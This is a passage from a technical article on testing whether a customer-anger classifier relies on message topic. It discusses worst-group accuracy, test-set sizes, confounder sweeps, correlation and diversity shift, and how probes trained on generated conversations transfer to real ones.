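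$$\text{accuracy}(p) = R + p\,(A - R)$$

when both aligned cells are the same size and both reversed cells are too. The gap, A − R, is therefore the slope of a straight line. For the detector that relies on topic, accuracy falls by five points whenever the share of messages that fit the rule falls by ten. With two topics and two labels, the gap is also exactly half of Zhou and colleagues' Bias@C.

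A performance gap can have causes other than a spurious correlation, such as calm billing messages that sound irritable. Testing an ordinarily trained detector on the same messages helps identify such causes, because both detectors would do worse on those messages.

Averages within cells can also hide reliance on topic, for example when anger depends on narrower topics within billing. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such hidden groups without topic labels. They trained hundreds of models for each dataset and searched the unfamiliar test data for examples on which the models that did better on familiar data did worse. In CivilComments, they found a set of about 25,000 such comments among the 52,823 unfamiliar ones, even though models that did better on familiar data also did better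 on the unfamiliar comments as a whole.

The researchers chose the comments because they showed the reverse pattern, so the pattern alone isn't surprising. But they checked it on models they hadn't used in the search, and neither random subsets nor the most often misclassified examples showed it. The result shows that a good average can coexist with widespread failure, though it doesn't identify topic as the cause.

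### How many messages a cell needs

A random tenth of the company's 1,000 messages would contain only about ten calm billing messages. If the detector got eight of them right, its true accuracy in that cell could be almost anything from poor to excellent:

| Test messages in the cell | Correct | 95% interval for the accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 49% to 94% |
| 20 | 16 | 58% to 92% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |
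| 400 | 320 | 76% to 84% |

Measured worst-group accuracy also tends to be too low on small test sets, because it is the lowest of several uncertain estimates. A detector whose true accuracy is 84% in all four cells would have a measured worst-group accuracy of about 75% on average with 20 messages per cell, and about 80% with 100. Comparing worst-group accuracies from test sets of different sizes can therefore be misleading.

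The gap doesn't have this bias and uses all four cells, but it is uncertain by about 16 points either way with 20 messages per cell, or about 7 points with 100. A company with very small cells could detect the 50-point gap in the example, but it couldn't rule out a 10-point gap.

### Why random splits and generated tests mislead

Random splits preserve the correlation between topic and label, and they are too easy for other reasons. *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues, 2020) compared them with new samples of similar text on seven language tasks. The new samples included tweets from the day after the training data ended and news headlines from a later year.

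Søgaard and colleagues mostly measured the share of a simple baseline's errors that a model avoided. For sorting headlines by genre, this was 68% on random splits and 62% on new headlines. For detecting whether someone had swapped two neighbouring words in a sentence, it fell from 81% to 45% when the sentences came from a different collection of books. Even testing only on sentences longer than any in training overestimated performance on five of the seven tasks. They recommend several independently collected test sets or, failing that, deliberately biased splits.

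Generated test sets can also be too easy. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (2025) found that language models scored higher on model-written benchmarks than on human-written versions, even though people often rated the generated items as more valid. A quick human check of the company's generated messages therefore wouldn't show whether they are as difficult as real ones.

Using the same generator for training and testing is another risk, because the detector can benefit from patterns in that generator's output. For example, the rule based only on topic and source would score 87.5% on the first balanced dataset.

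The company's most valuable test data is therefore its 100 original calm billing messages and 100 original angry delivery messages. A language model can write more messages like these for training, but generated messages can't replace real ones in a test. The company could set aside 50 messages from each of these two small cells, and 50 from each large cell, before it generates any new ones.

The five-part cross-validation described earlier works well for choosing a method, but it tests five slightly different detectors rather than the one the company will use. After choosing a method, the company can test the finished detector on the messages it set aside.

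### Landeiro and Culotta's sweep over shift strengths

A single reversed test set measures a classifier's performance at only one strength of correlation. In *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias* (2016), Landeiro and Culotta tested classifiers across a range of strengths. They studied confounders, which are variables linked to both the text and the label. In one task, the classifier predicted from tweets whether a user lived in New York or Los Angeles, with gender as the confounder.

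The researchers started with 6,000 users, evenly divided among the four combinations of city and gender. From these they drew training and test sets in which the share of men who lived in New York varied from 10% to 90%. The overall shares of men and of New Yorkers stayed the same in training and testing, so only the strength of the link between gender and city changed. They didn't alter any tweets or labels, and they averaged accuracy over five samples for each pair of training and test strengths.

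In the experiments, the shift was the difference between the training and test correlations, and it could be as large as 1.6. The company's swap takes the correlation from 0.6 to −0.6, a shift of 1.2. As the shift grew, the accuracy of ordinary logistic regression, a linear classifier, fell from 85% to 60%.

Their remedy was back-door adjustment, the averaging method that Ding and colleagues later applied to clinical notes:

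$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_z p(y\mid x,z)\,p(z)$$

Here z is the confounder, which the classifier receives as an extra input during training. Because this input already accounts for gender, words such as "makeup" and "bestie" get weights close to zero. Landeiro and Culotta could strengthen this effect by making the extra input ten times as large, which lets the classifier use it with a smaller weight. In Puli and colleagues' experiment, the shortcut's size also made the classifier more likely to use it, but here the larger input reduces the classifier's reliance on the misleading words.

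In one setting, adjustment raised accuracy from 60% to 81%. For shifts of 0.6 or more, the stronger adjustment and discarding did best, beating ordinary training by about 20 points. When there was no shift, the stronger adjustment lowered accuracy by about two points at most.

The effects were much smaller on film reviews, where the label was sentiment and the confounder was whether the film was horror. Relatively few reviews were about horror films, so even a large change in their sentiment had little effect on average accuracy. Discarding did about ten points worse there than the other methods because it left so few reviews to train on.

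### Shifts that happened by themselves

The same paper tests a complete reversal of the correlation. The task was to predict a Canadian politician's party from speeches. The Liberals governed during the 36th Parliament and the Conservatives during the 39th, so a classifier trained on the earlier speeches could learn to recognise the governing party instead of the Liberals. With only five training examples from the later parliament, discarding beat the other methods by 5 to 15 points, but with 58, adjustment did better.

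Landeiro and Culotta (2018), in *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift*, added a case in which the confounder was a topic, healthcare. They predicted the party of members of the US Congress from their tweets. They trained on four-week periods in late 2013 and tested on different politicians in periods from January 2014 to August 2016.

The natural shift never exceeded about 0.4, a third of the company's, but F1 for ordinary training still fell from 0.785 with no shift to 0.64 at the largest. The adjusted classifier scored about 8 points higher there, which suggests that the changing link between healthcare and party caused a little over half of the drop. Other changes in politics and language may have caused the rest.

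The 2018 paper also shows when adjustment can fail:

- **Wrong annotations.** In a test on the Twitter data where the link between gender and city had weakened, adjustment raised F1 from 0.78 to 0.82. This advantage shrank as the researchers assigned the wrong gender to more of the training users. Errors in the company's topic labels could have the same effect.
- **A confounder the text barely reveals.** Adjusting for the reviewer's gender slightly reduced F1 on Yelp reviews. A classifier trained to guess gender from those reviews reached an F1 of only 0.64, so there was little for the adjustment to correct.

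A sweep can also help choose settings. Landeiro and Culotta drew validation sets with different correlations from the training data, then chose the adjustment strength that best balanced a high average F1 against a low standard deviation across those sets. The company could choose the IRM penalty the same way, without using its final test messages.

### Reducing the sweep to a slope

*Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts* (2023) summarises a sweep by fitting a line to performance against shift. A slope of zero means the shift does not affect performance.

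Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, provide software for such sweeps and used it to compare training methods. Their training data had the same imbalance as the company's, with the label four times as common in one source as in the other, and their main test reversed it. These are the worst-group accuracies after the reversal, averaged over datasets on drug abuse, hospital deaths and hate speech:

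| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 57% |
| Discarding | 65% |
| Repeating texts from small cells | 64% |
| IRM | 59% |
| Group DRO | 57% |

Simple balancing did best, and none of the 15 other methods in the comparison averaged above 62%. Ordinary training still failed even when Tan and colleagues used the reversed data to choose the best moment to stop it.

Worst-group accuracy on familiar data was a poor predictor of worst-group accuracy after a shift. This is only weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because it comes from five runs per dataset, all with the same settings. The strength of the correlation between topic and label in the test data was a much better predictor, explaining 86% to 97% of the variation.

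Much of that second result probably comes from the change in cell sizes. Resampling changes those sizes but not the texts in the cells, so a fixed classifier's accuracy within a cell should stay about the same. The "groups" in these results are therefore probably whole sources or labels, whose accuracy is an average over two cells and changes with the mix. If so, the company can calculate most of the curve from its four cell accuracies, but it needs new messages to find out whether the texts within the cells have changed.

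### Changed correlations and unseen topics

All of these sweeps use topics or sources that appeared in training. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, separate this kind of change, which they call correlation shift, from diversity shift, where the new data contains features that the training data lacked, or the reverse. For a feature z that shouldn't determine the label, with training distribution p and test distribution q, they define

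$$D_{\text{div}}=\tfrac12\int_{\mathcal S}|p(z)-q(z)|\,dz$$

$$D_{\text{cor}}=\tfrac12\int_{\mathcal T}\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y |p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz$$

Here S contains the values of z that occur in only one of the two distributions, and T contains those that occur in both. Both measures run from 0 to 1. For topics, the integrals become sums.

In the company's swap, both topics remain equally common, but one topic's anger rate falls from 0.8 to 0.2 and the other's rises from 0.2 to 0.8. Correlation shift is therefore 0.6 and diversity shift is 0. If every new message were about the mobile app instead, diversity shift would be 1 and correlation shift would be 0.

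Ye and colleagues tested a range of training methods on image datasets and found that most beat ordinary training on at most one of the two kinds of shift. The same could happen with text. A detector that has learned "invoice means angry" might do well on messages about the app, because they rarely mention invoices, but fail once invoices improve and customers mention them without anger. Another detector might ignore topic words but recognise anger only through complaints such as "left in the rain". It would still work after the invoices improve, but it would miss the anger in "it crashes every time I log in".

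This affects how to interpret the evidence for each method. Grunenwald and colleagues found large gains for IRM in tests that reversed the shortcut, and the gains from rewriting restaurant reviews also came from such tests, while Wegge and Klinger's tests left out whole topics.

Tests on unseen topics can also be easier than they look. *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification* (2024) describes topic leakage, where topics with different names share content. If restaurants are in the training data and cooking is in the test data, much of the test vocabulary will also appear in training. The company would have the same problem if it trained on "delivery" and tested on "returns", since both involve parcels and couriers. Before leaving a topic out, the company should check how similar that topic's texts are to those in the remaining topics.

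### How well one kind of text covers another

If a detector trained on a few topics works on the rest, the company doesn't need to generate messages about every topic. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, investigated this in October 2026 for activation probes, the type of classifier that McKenzie and colleagues trained. The probes learned from generated conversations and had to detect three concepts:

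| Concept | Test distributions | Test conversations |
|---|---|---|
| The situation is high-stakes | 4 | 4,408 |
| The assistant's reply could harm a person | 4 | 866 |
| The assistant's reply follows the user's instruction | 6 | 1,188 |

The 14 distributions ranged from medical transcripts to moral dilemmas. Nine consisted of pairs of conversations with the same user messages but different final replies. In each pair, either one reply was harmful and the other harmless, or one followed the instruction and the other didn't. A probe that recognised only the topic would give both conversations the same score, so its area under the ROC curve would be 0.5, the level expected by chance.

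The company could build a similar test by asking people to write an angry and a calm message about the same event. These pairs rule out topic as a shortcut, but other shortcuts may remain. For example, in two of Checkervarty's nine paired sets, one reply was a refusal written from a template, which a probe could recognise by its wording.

To measure transfer, Checkervarty trained a probe on one kind of conversation and tested it on the other kinds for the same concept. The real conversations came from the same sources as the test distributions but didn't overlap with them. These are the median areas under the ROC curve:

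| Concept | Generated conversations | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Instruction | 0.80 | 0.59 |

The order is the same in both columns, but transfer looks much better on generated conversations. A company that measured transfer only on those would probably overestimate how well its classifier works on new topics.

Within a single kind of conversation, the three concepts were about equally easy to learn. A probe typically reached half of its eventual improvement after 7 to 11 generated examples of the kind it was tested on. When the examples mixed several kinds of conversation, it needed about 8 for high-stakes situations, 18 for harmful replies and 117 for instruction-following. When Checkervarty removed the examples of the kind being tested, the remaining examples still provided 95% of the improvement for high-stakes situations,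 but only 67% for instruction-following.

Breadth is therefore necessary for instruction-following but hardly needed for high-stakes situations. Checkervarty also saw this effect when comparing prompts. With 590 generated examples, describing every kind of conversation to the generator raised the average score from 0.71 to 0.84 for instruction-following but made almost no difference for harmful replies.

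To find out which case anger resembles, the company can train on balanced messages from one topic and test on each of the others. Checkervarty gives a rough rule for how many times more examples a mixture needs than a set of the right kind alone:

$$\hat R = 1 + 2(K-1)(1-T)$$

K is the number of kinds and T is the transfer score. With five topics and a transfer score of 0.95, the rule gives 1.4, so a few topics may cover the rest. With a score of 0.7, it gives 3.4, so the company should generate messages about all five. On real conversations, the rule's result was within a factor of two of the measured value for 12 of the 14 distributions.

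The rule may not carry over exactly to topics, because Checkervarty's kinds of conversation differed in format as well as subject, and the study covered only three concepts. The rule also doesn't remove the need for balancing, because the training sets had equal numbers of both labels and Checkervarty didn't deliberately link any kind of conversation to a label. Even if billing messages alone were enough to teach a detector about anger, adding mostly calm delivery messages could still teach it to associate delivery with calm.

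### The minimum evidence for a claim of topic robustness

A developer who claims that a classifier is robust to topic should report at least:

1. the number of original test texts in every cell, with confirmation that no rewrites of them were in the training data;
2. the accuracy in every cell with its uncertainty, the average, the worst-group accuracy, and the gap between aligned and reversed cells;
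3. the same figures for an ordinarily trained classifier on the same texts;
4. the accuracy with the correlation reversed, and whether it comes from new texts or from recalculating the balanced results;
5. the variation over several training runs, and which data the developer used to choose the settings.

If the claim extends to new topics, the report also needs the accuracy on each topic left out of training and an estimate of how much those topics overlap with the others. A claim about other companies' customers needs real messages from at least one of those companies. With only the five items above, the company could claim that its detector works about equally well whether an angry customer writes about a bill or a parcel, but it would have no evidence yet for messages about the mobile app.
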